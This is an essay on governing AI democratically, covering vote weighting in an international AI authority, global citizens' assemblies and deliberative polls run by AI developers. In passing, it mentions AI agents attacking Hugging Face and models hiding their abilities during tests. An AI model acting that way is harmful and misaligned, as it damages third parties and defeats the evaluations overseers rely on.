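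Population and GDP would determine the weight of each country's votes at first. The initiative includes GDP because three billion people cannot read or lack internet access. This is an odd reason to reduce a country's votes, because its government can read even if many of its citizens cannot. GDP's influence would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread, and *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* envisages phasing it out within a fixed number of years.

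The United States has about 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its GDP, while India has about 18% of the people and 4% of the GDP. If population and GDP counted equally and every country took part, the United States would start with about 15% of the votes and India with 11%. Once only population counted, India's share would rise to 18% and the US share would fall to 4%, so the United States would have to sign a treaty under which it would later lose most of its votes.

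*Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* proposes that the charter become binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it. The American constitution needed nine of 13 states, or 69%, and bound only those that ratified. A charter that also bound the other 35% would break with the ordinary rule that a treaty binds only states that consent to it.

The United States and China could join at any time, but neither would take part until the other did. This should reassure each that the other will not write the rules alone. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes temporary advantages for the first seven states and AI companies to join. That might attract early members, though later ones may resent it.

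The plan has since come to favour the great powers. In January 2025, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) called for "geopolitical realism", which meant more decision-making power for the United States, China and other powerful states. A later appeal from Guerreschi seeks a treaty led by President Trump and Xi Jinping, and argues that "it is all in the hands of two men". MIRI's drafts shifted the same way. Both groups began with a broad membership and no veto, then gave more power to the states they thought they could not do without.

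### What the public prefers

Voters seem more willing to share power than these plans assume. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States for *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. People chose between versions of the UN that differed in vote shares, vetoes, the majority needed and how far decisions would bind states (Good Authority, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*).

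LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* reports wide support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority and for giving control to organs that represent citizens more directly. It also reports that the most popular rule was often not the one the UN has now. A later study, Ghassim's *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, reports majority support for much stronger and more democratic global governance.

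People's answers in the 2022 experiment also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. This matters for AI because any move away from American dominance would leave the United States with less influence. The respondents also gave up nothing by choosing among versions of the UN. An American might like the idea of a fairer UN and still object when a foreign majority stops an American company from releasing a model.

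### Would the leading states join without a veto?

Some historical evidence suggests that they would not. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, would not have let any country veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which expected to be in the minority, rejected it. More recently, the United States voted against appointing the UN AI Panel, even though the panel is purely advisory.

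Yet the United States, Russia and China all belong to the nuclear agency and the ozone treaty without a veto in either, but those bodies required less of them. Nuclear inspectors mainly check countries without nuclear weapons, and the makers of ozone-damaging gases had substitutes to sell. A body that could halt American companies' most valuable projects would require much more, so the United States would probably insist on a veto at first.

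Critics reply that when one state has a veto, the others are merely consulted. This is true of ordinary decisions in Forethought's proposal, where one state has a majority and can act alone. But a state that can only block decisions still has to bargain, because others may be able to block them too. In the five-member example, the other four members have 60% of the power even when A has a veto.

How much this helps outsiders depends on what happens when a vote fails. If developers may release what they like unless the body stops them, an American veto protects every American release, and Kenya has at most a right to be heard. If developers need the body's permission, a failed vote means no release. Kenya could then join other states in refusing permission, and the American veto would not help the developer.

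Outsiders should therefore care more about who can refuse permission than about who can veto a ban. In the two-state council, strict limits stay in place when a vote fails, but only the United States and China can make it fail. If any ten states from at least three regions could also refuse an exception, the rest of the world would have real power over the decision. The leading states would resist this, though perhaps less than they would resist a body that could impose new restrictions on them by majority vote.

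A veto can also expire, as the American one did at Intelsat. Forethought's draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. That could be too late for the other founders, because a country that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need its partners. The other founders would do better to have the first treaty set a date for reducing the American votes.

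Some states may decide to organise without one of the leading powers. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that will make the organization's decisions and a secretariat that will carry them out. Its members will have no direct authority over American developers. The American government prefers voluntary measures, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

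*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, calls for international institutions that do not collapse under geopolitical rivalry. A body that one superpower dominates, or that the other refuses to join, would have difficulty meeting that standard.

Combining the GEF's 60% threshold with Intelsat's 40% cap might come closer. A decision would need the support of 60% of member states and 60% of votes allocated by computing power, with no country holding more than 40% of those votes. If the remaining votes followed each country's 2025 share of the largest AI clusters, the United States would have 40%, China 36% and everyone else 24%. The United States could pass the computing-power test with either China or the rest of the world, but not alone. China and the rest could also outvote the United States, but only if every other country with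 computing power voted together. The United States would object to that, and the two sides could bargain over when the cap would take effect.

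## Designing a global citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly gives seats to ordinary people chosen by lottery, whereas governments cast the votes in a body of states, however fairly those votes are shared out. Organisers have held at least two assemblies on climate change with members drawn from the whole world. An assembly on AI would face most of the same practical problems.

### The assemblies of 2021 and 2026

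The first Global Assembly met online in 2021 to consider how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. A hundred people spent 68 hours on the question over 11 weeks, according to a summary of the *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*. Mellier and Wilson (2023), two of the organisers, describe the assembly in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* as an attempt to make up for some failings of nearly 30 years of UN climate summits.

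The assembly presented a declaration at that year's summit in Glasgow. *Global Assembly demands climate action* reports that the declaration called for, among other things, adding a right to a clean environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. António Guterres had praised the assembly, but governments did not mention it in the pact they agreed at the summit. The next July, the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean environment by 161 votes to 0, without amending the Universal Declaration. Campaigners had wanted this for decades, so the citizens' assembly probably had little to do with it.

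*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the assembly and openly describes what went wrong. Among the problems that the political theorist John Dryzek, who had helped propose the idea a decade earlier, lists in the foreword are that some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate, and that others had poor internet connections or lived in war zones. He also notes that real challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability hardly appeared in the proceedings. Dryzek still calls the assembly a landmark, because it showed that ordinary people from around the world could discuss a complex subject productively. The lead evaluator had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation was not fully independent, but that makes its criticisms more credible.

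The second assembly, on food and climate, began on 17 January 2026.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105, from more than 60 countries |
| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours over 8 weeks |
| Result | A declaration | 22 calls to action |
| Main audience | The UN climate summit in Glasgow | Policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week |

*How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) reports that each of the assembly's calls won at least 85% support. One asks governments to tie at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practice. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article, works for the Iswe Foundation, which helped run the assembly, so an independent evaluation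 would be more convincing.

Brazil, which held the presidency of the 2025 climate summit, belongs to a coalition that endorsed the process, which is weaker than accepting the 22 calls. The summit took place two months before the assembly first met, so negotiators could not have used the results. Organisers instead presented them in London in June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Wilson writes that it is now up to governments whether they listen. Both assemblies were only "heard" on the authority scale.

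A global assembly needs more helpers than members. In the 2021 assembly, each member had a community host, a local organisation that arranged internet access, payment and live translation. Each group of four to six members also had a facilitator and a notetaker. With groups of five, 100 members need about 140 hosts, facilitators and notetakers. France's climate convention, whose 150 members met in person and mostly in one language, cost about €5.4 million. An online assembly avoids most travel and hotel costs but has to pay for translation into dozens of languages.

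### Who commissions it, and what they ask

Who commissions an assembly largely determines who will pay attention to its results. Writing in Fortune (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, wanted the UN to commission an assembly on AI. Others would design and run it, including leaders in AI and participatory democracy and former members of citizens' assemblies. If the UN commissioned the assembly, the recommendations would have an official recipient. But governments might restrict the question put to the assembly, as they did when they barred the UN's two AI bodies from addressing military AI.

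Claire Mellier told International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, that a global assembly should work closely with climate summits without depending on them. An independent assembly can choose its own questions, but no one is obliged to respond to it. A frontier developer could commission an assembly and act on the results within weeks, but it could also choose a question that suits it and ignore results it dislikes. It would probably be best for an institution with real power to commission the assembly and promise to respond, then leave the rest to organisers it cannot dismiss. Executives of frontier developers should not be organisers, since the members may have to judge their companies.

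The wording of the question matters too. In 2026 the organisers asked what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, which left members free to defend the present system. Organisers of an assembly on AI could similarly ask "What limits, if any, should developers observe, and who should set them?", because "How should the world slow down AI?" would presuppose that the world should slow it down.

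A broad question lets members raise problems the organisers missed, but it tends to produce a long list of requests that officials can choose from. A regulator could make more use of the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a developer may publish the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a virus. Organisers could start with a narrow question and let a large majority of members change it after the first few sessions.

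### Drawing the lottery

No register lists everyone in the world, so the 2026 organisers drew places first. An algorithm picked points on a map, weighted by population and tilted slightly towards regions at risk from climate change. Local organisations looked for possible members near each point, and a second lottery chose 105 of them.

This method reaches people who have no phone or email address, but local organisations may mostly find people they already know, and anyone who distrusts such organisations will probably refuse. In 2021 the organisers tried to balance members' attitudes to climate change as well as their age, gender, education and income. An AI assembly should do the same with attitudes to AI, or its members could mostly be enthusiasts and people who fear for their jobs.

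With 105 seats for 8.2 billion people, each seat represents about 78 million. If organisers could hold a lottery in which everyone had the same chance, a country with 1% of the world's people, roughly Germany's share, would have a 35% chance of getting no seats (0.99^105). A country of 10 million people, about the population of Portugal, would have an 88% chance of getting none.

Organisers can reduce the role of chance by stratifying, or dividing the population into groups and giving each a fixed number of seats. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so it should get about 20 seats, but a plain lottery could easily give it anything from 12 to 28. Stratifying by region fixes the number at 20. Stratifying by country would guarantee a seat to each of the roughly 19 countries with more than 78 million people. India would have about 19 members, China 18 and the United States 4.

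It barely helps Portugal, which would have to share a seat with other small countries. If the group had 78 million people in total, Portugal would still have an 87% chance of not getting the seat. Only a bigger assembly, or extra seats for small countries, would help much.

| | 105 members, plain lottery | 105 members, stratified by country | 1,000 members, plain lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per seat | 78 million | 78 million | 8.2 million |
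| Chance of no member, country with 1% of the world's people | 35% | 0% | Less than 0.01% |
| Chance of no member, country of 10 million | 88% | 87% | 30% |
| Margin of error on an evenly split vote | 10 points | Slightly under 10 points | 3 points |

The last row gives the 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) for *n* members. Halving the margin takes four times as many members. Stratifying helps only if the groups disagree with each other. Suppose half the world supports a proposal by 70% to 30% and the other half opposes it by the same margin. Fixing the number of seats for each half would cut the margin of error from 9.6 points to 8.8.

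These figures assume that nobody refuses to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger. They also measure how well the members represent what the world's people would think after the same discussions, so they are little guide to the views of people who never heard the evidence.

A simple lottery of the world's population for 105 seats would draw members from about 43 countries on average. The 2026 assembly had members from more than 60, so its organisers must have spread the seats more widely than such a lottery would. That seems sensible for a body that has to look global, though it gives people in small countries a better chance of a seat than people in large ones.

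Larger groups also cost more and are harder to run. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions, and pointed out that even a group of 10,000 leaves out nearly everyone. If the first point holds, enlarging an assembly would mainly make it look more representative, and the money might do more good paying for local meetings that anyone can join.

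### Helping people take part

In 2021 organisers used English as the common language, and hosts translated for members who did not speak it. This let people from different continents talk to each other, but members who did not speak English relied on a host to take part. Organisers told hosts not to influence the discussion, though even a careful interpreter chooses which words to use. Grouping members by language would avoid this problem, but a Hindi-speaking group, for example, would be almost entirely Indian and would hear little from people in other countries.

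The 2026 assembly grouped members by time zone so that nobody had to meet in the middle of the night. This meant that a member in Peru might rarely speak to one in Indonesia, and notes passed between groups are a poor substitute for talking directly. Mixing the groups for a few sessions would help.

Recruiting the hosts is a large job. Community Organisers' *Global Citizen's Assembly* (2026) describes how one British group had to find them for all of North America and the United Kingdom. In some countries, hosts for an AI assembly might also need to protect members who criticised a state-backed AI company. Organisers could keep those members' names private and publish their arguments anonymously.

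### Evidence and discussion

A committee of nine experts oversaw the evidence in 2021. A committee like this can remove plain errors, but its own assumptions may go unchallenged. That may be one reason assembly members heard so little criticism of mainstream views. The 2026 organisers also treated members' experience as evidence, so a fisherman from Indonesia could describe how his daily catch had fallen from 20 kilos or more to four or five.

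Some of the people who know most about AI work for its developers. Excluding them would deprive assembly members of useful facts, but putting them in charge would be worse. Organisers could let opposing camps choose their own witnesses and question each other's, as lawyers do in court. Members would see where experts disagree, though a confident speaker might persuade them with a weak case. The UN AI Panel's reports could give members a common starting point, and members could use part of the budget to call their own witnesses.

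Facilitators keep a few people from doing all the talking, and software can help. Tang describes an online event in which 44 groups of ten used an AI system that displayed transcripts, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Seoul district where 50 randomly chosen residents discussed climate policy while AI sorted and summarised other citizens' comments for them. An assembly on AI should be especially cautious about such software, because the supplier may be a company whose conduct the members are discussing. Human notetakers should at least check the summaries.

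### The vote and the reply

If 58 of 105 members supported a proposal, it would pass by a simple majority. But with a margin of error of 10 points, that result would be weak evidence that most people in the world would agree after similar discussions. The proposal would need about 63 votes, or 60%, to clear the margin.

Very high thresholds favour proposals that nobody minds much. In Tang's event, a proposal went forward only if everyone at the table could live with it, so the most drastic ideas never advanced. But a drastic proposal, such as a worldwide ban on some kind of model, might still be right. An assembly could instead require 60% support for a recommendation and publish every vote count, along with the losing side's reasons.

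Getting governments to respond to an assembly's recommendations is harder. France's climate convention made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a better rule, which requires its parliament to discuss the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for any it rejects.

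A global assembly on AI could ask for a similar promise before it meets. The commissioning institution would name an official who must answer each recommendation within, say, three months and report on progress a year later. That would raise the assembly's authority from "heard" to "must be answered". If no institution with power over AI will promise this, it is questionable whether 105 people should give up 42 hours each to take part.

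### The Citizens' Track

In 2024, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, set out five templates for global deliberation on AI. The first four were a stand-alone global assembly, a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, a set of dialogues spread across many countries, and an online process for gathering large numbers of opinions. The last and cheapest was to add questions about AI to deliberations already being planned.

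The group's newer plan combines several of these. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, July 2026) proposes linking local "community assemblies", which people organise for themselves, to global deliberation and then to official talks. The links are called docking points, and one might be a session of the AI Dialogue at which governments discuss what the assemblies said. The plan is aimed at the Dialogue and at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, and it borrows from a similar track at the 2025 climate summit.

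The plan is based on more than 80 public exercises on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The exercises averaged about 2,500 participants each, so some must have been much larger and less intensive than a citizens' assembly. They show that people in many countries are willing to discuss AI. The white paper's claim that public participation overcomes "geopolitical and corporate gridlock" is less certain, since neither global assembly on climate did so.

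The plan is weakest at its docking points, where the white paper asks leaders to provide space to hear, consider and engage with what the public has said. A leader could do all three and change nothing. The campaign has since concentrated on the local half of the plan. According to the Citizens' Track on AI website, it held workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This local work is a practical place to start because it doesn't need any government's permission, but it postpones the question of who must reply to the public.

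### An assembly to set the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang propose a more ambitious citizens' assembly, which would help set the pace at which developers improve frontier models. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and governments. They base their case on the stag hunt, a puzzle from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter would leave only for fear that someone else will.

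Suppose that in a stag hunt a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and staying at your post after someone has left is worth nothing. With one partner, staying is the better choice if you think the partner is more than 40% likely to stay too. With five partners who decide independently, each must be at least 83% likely to stay, because all five have to. A few developers and two rival governments would therefore need to be very confident in one another before any of them slowed down.

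Landemore and Tang think it could come from verification, which outside evaluators inside the companies have begun to offer, and from a witness that every side finds credible, unlike evaluators whom the developers engage. People chosen by lottery from the whole world have no stake in any company and cannot run for re-election.

This only works if the race is a stag hunt, because reassurance would not sway a government that would rather win than slow down together. President Trump dismissed the September warnings about the speed of AI as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). These statements do not show what either government would do if it trusted the other, but they give little sign that mistrust is the only obstacle.

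The lottery would draw about 18 of the assembly's 105 members from China, and organisers could hardly recruit them without the Chinese government's consent. American officials might then suspect those members of following government instructions. But excluding them would leave the Chinese government with no reason to accept the assembly's conclusions. Organisers could reduce the suspicion by publishing how the vote would have gone without each country's members in turn.

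Landemore wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Noema, August 2026) that a global assembly, ideally combined with local referendums, would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. Landemore has also proposed a quicker, three-tier consultation.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Assembly members are much better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable than to judge whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test. An evaluator might estimate that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but no test can show whether that risk is worth taking to get a cure for a disease two years sooner. Members are badly placed to judge whether a model has hidden its abilities because experts disagree about this, and 42 hours of briefings would mostly teach members which experts to trust.

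An assembly that needs eight weeks to reach a vote is too slow to respond to emergencies such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 essay, suggests that assemblies could instead set limits beforehand on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

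An assembly might, for instance, let officials disconnect a dangerous model for up to 72 hours, provided they publish their reasons within a month. A second assembly could then judge whether they had kept to those terms. It should have new members, because people who wrote a rule may be reluctant to admit that it failed. Setting limits in advance also restrains officials who might use an emergency as an excuse, for example to shut down a model that had embarrassed them.

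Some proposals would give a body chosen by lottery more direct power. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. Developers and others would draft "constitutions", documents that set out the principles an AI model should follow, and the council would choose three of them. The plan ties the choice to federal contracts, which gives developers a reason to accept it.

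Two-year terms would let members learn much more than they could in eight weeks. But they would also give lobbyists time to get to know the members, and few people with small children or a business can leave for that long. Ordinary people can choose between finished documents, but whoever drafts the documents decides what the options are. A global version would have no federal contracts to offer, but several governments could agree to buy only from developers that complied.

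### Does whoever frames the question decide the answer?

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the options, so they may determine the result without meaning to. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021) compared assemblies on climate change and found that the scope of the question, the use of voting and the policies put to members all had major effects on what members recommended, so no assembly simply reflected what citizens already wanted.

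Wilson writes that nobody engineered the 29-point shift on forests and farming in 2026. That may well be true, but the results of one assembly cannot establish it, since members might have changed their minds because the evidence was good or because the organisers picked experts who mostly agreed.

Organisers could test whether the experts' framing affects the vote by running two assemblies at once on the same question, with different teams choosing the experts. If each had 105 members, chance alone could easily make their votes differ by up to about 14 percentage points. A bigger gap would suggest that the framing had mattered. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also proposes parallel citizens' juries for AI, but gives each a separate subject, such as safety or the economy, which would cover more ground without providing this check. Two assemblies would cost about twice as much as one,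 but the expense seems worthwhile before governments act on a recommendation that affects everybody.

This matters more because so few people organise global assemblies. Wilson helped organise the 2021 assembly, works for a foundation that helped run the next one and co-wrote the Citizens' Track white paper. That experience is valuable, but an assembly on AI should have at least some organisers and critics who have not spent years campaigning for one.

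### The danger of deciding too early

An assembly might also settle a question before anyone understands it. If 105 people from 60 countries declared that AI systems must never have legal rights, or that nobody should ever build superintelligence, governments might treat that as humanity's decision for decades. A mistake would be harder to reverse if the assembly had a stronger claim to speak for the world.

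The 2026 organisers drew their locations in September 2025 and finished in March 2026. At the pace the UN AI Panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have roughly doubled in those six months, so evidence that was current when the locations were drawn could be out of date by the time members voted.

This is a reason to give recommendations an expiry date, perhaps two years, after which a new assembly would have to renew them. It is a weaker reason to wait, because developers are already making choices that may be just as hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, without asking the public. Where members are unsure, they could recommend the option that leaves more choices open and state what evidence would change their minds.

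### The case for local bodies

Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, in DemocracyNext's *AI Localism paper*, argue that a global assembly sounds good but that no public authority "with teeth" exists at that level. They prefer local and regional assemblies, assemblies on EU policy, training for communities and local control of data. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, so the objection is to the global level rather than the method.

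Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an encouraging precedent. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory to splice DNA, and the mayor feared a plague. The city set up a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. They allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had proposed. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with drawing biotechnology companies to the city. The presence of Harvard and MIT must have helped at least as much, but the rules evidently did not drive the companies away.

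The board had influence because the city could regulate a building within its limits. Local assemblies on AI could have the same advantage when a school district considers buying an AI tutor or a company wants land and water for a data centre. They also need less translation than a global one, and their members can see whether anybody followed their advice.

The people at risk from the Cambridge laboratory mostly lived near it, but a frontier model can harm a hospital in Peru whatever the residents near its developer's offices decide. The local assemblies with the most power over frontier developers would be in places like California, so relying on them would give Californians still more say and Kenyans none. Local assemblies are therefore a good way to decide how people should use AI, but not how developers should build it.

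Another criticism applies to assemblies at every level. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and short deliberations, and too little to the lasting groups through which people shape politics. An assembly's members go home after a few weeks, so they can't keep up pressure for years as a trade union or political party can. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that Anna Mbabazi, a farmer who took part in 2026, later started an assembly in her own village in Uganda. This is a modest result, but former members who stay organised could at least keep asking why the assembly's recommendations have had no reply.

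Verhulst and Chwalisz's list suggests a way to find an authority that can compel developers to act. The EU can pass binding laws on AI, and developers want to sell there. A global assembly could address its recommendations to the European Commission as well as the UN, and the Commission could promise to answer them, as it already must for a petition signed by a million Europeans. People in Kenya or Peru would still depend on European officials to act, but those officials could make a frontier developer change its model.

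## Deliberative polls and mass consultations run online

Frontier developers can change their models without an order from the EU, and several have asked the public what changes it would like. Some paid for deliberative polls, which survey a sample of people before and after they study a subject. Others put questions online to anyone they could reach. Both methods can be quicker than a global assembly, partly because the participants don't have to agree on a list of recommendations.

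### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988 and now directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. It has six steps:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey its members.
2. The members receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, which agree on questions for experts.
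4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. The members take the same survey again.
6. A control group takes both surveys but has no briefing or discussion.

A deliberative poll estimates what people would think about a subject after considering it, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now, which may be little more than a guess if the subject is unfamiliar. A government that acts on the result of a deliberative poll may therefore surprise voters who did not take part.

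Comparing participants with a control group shows how much of a change came from deliberating. In a 2023 poll on chatbots, Germans rated, from 0 to 10, a proposal to make them as humanlike as possible even if users don't know they are talking to one. Support among those who deliberated fell from 2.76 to 2.07, but it also fell by about 0.5 in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news. Deliberation therefore explains at most about 0.2 of the 0.7-point drop, a difference small enough to be chance.

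In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend together discussing five national issues. About a year later, their voting intentions still differed significantly from those of a control group.

### Meta's forums

Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced deliberative polls as "a new method for making decisions" at the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Stanford's lab has helped run the main ones, and Meta lists their samples:

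| Date | People | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Principles for chatbots |
| October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Personalised and humanlike AI agents |
| November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | Uses of AI agents, with five other companies |

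The 2022 forum was the first global deliberative poll. Participants spoke 23 languages and considered 56 proposals, mostly about how far Meta should police private spaces in virtual reality. The participants came from a sample of social media users, so people who were offline could not be selected, and China was largely unrepresented.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* reports that support for letting platforms see video from private spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. The lab concluded that participants rejected harsher penalties, although 54% ended up favouring stopping these creators from making money from their spaces.

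After the forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer creators of virtual worlds "mute assist", which detects speech automatically. This is a change to a product, but it applies to public worlds, where participants already had fewer doubts about Meta's role.

### What the chatbot forum found

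The 2023 forum is the best documented of Meta's forums on AI. Meta chose the four countries it covered. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels that anyone can sign up for, and 1,545 of them, about 9%, took part. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and concluded that they could generalise the results to each country's whole population.

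That seems too confident. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, but a Pew survey a few months later found that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but the gap is very large. Weighting by age or education can't correct for the interest in AI that makes someone willing to spend a weekend discussing it.

Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, announced for Meta that opinions had shifted by up to 20.5% on some questions. But compared with control groups, deliberation had a significant effect on only four of 36 proposals in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two in each country, so the American discussions had little detectable effect on average opinion. The largest effect was in Brazil,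 where people turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

A lack of change can also be useful to know about, since it may mean that an opinion survived the best arguments against it. But a sponsor that sells chatbots has reason to welcome the changes that did occur. The share of people who had tried a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in every country, and the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, note that earlier research also found that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI. People may simply have learned that chatbots were useful, and outside advisers did check the briefing materials, but it would still be worth repeating the poll with briefings commissioned by a consumer group.

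Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results shaped its notices to users about data, its approach to chatbot memory, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. Participants had agreed that chatbots should use past conversations if users knew about it. Meta probably wanted to build chatbot memory anyway, and it names no product that it dropped because of the forum.

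*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes similar answers across the five countries polled in 2024 and support for humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results. Stanford's lab would call participants from every forum since 2022, some of whom had waited more than two years, to tell them what had happened.

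### The polls of 2025

Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for the November 2025 forum, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless there were safeguards, such as people approving an action before the agent completed it. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", a finding that is easy for a company to welcome because it supports what the company is already doing.

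The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes a July symposium to which the lab also invited industry. The topics included how to overcome obstacles to people adopting AI. People who want less AI adoption might reasonably prefer a different organiser.

A smaller poll in October 2025 dealt with law instead of product design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. The Colorado sample has a margin of error of about 14 points, so its percentages can give legislators only a rough guide. But the topics included developers' legal duties, which no company could settle for itself.

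### Consultations without random samples

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained a research model on it. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, gave the public unusual control over the wording, though the organisers supplied the first statements and only Americans took part.

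According to Landemore's August 2026 essay in Noema, the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial model. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

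Anthropic's next large exercise reached far more people but gave them less control. During one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that Anthropic set the main questions, while Claude chose the follow-ups, sorted the answers by subject and picked out quotations. The interview asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive.

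The interviews left out people who did not use Claude, including nearly everyone in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. About 23,000 interviews, or 29%, came from North America, which has about 5% of the world's people. Only about 2,000, or 2.5%, came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%. Anthropic says that the findings inform how it builds Claude and led to a new study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing, but it names no change to the model.

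OpenAI began by funding outside teams to design consultations. Its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* notes that OpenAI described this work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, one of the teams, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), tested a way to write rules for chatbots on subjects such as medical advice. They looked for statements that people who usually disagree could all support. GPT-4 turned these into draft rules, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. Each set of rules took about two weeks and $10,000, and at least three-quarters of Americans surveyed supported the results. OpenAI had no obligation to use the rules. Landemore, who advised the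 programme, writes that it never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support.

In 2025 OpenAI ran its own survey of about 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked possible answers from its models, and OpenAI compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. It found that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The survey had a clearer effect than the ten grants, but OpenAI designed it and decided which disagreements to act on.

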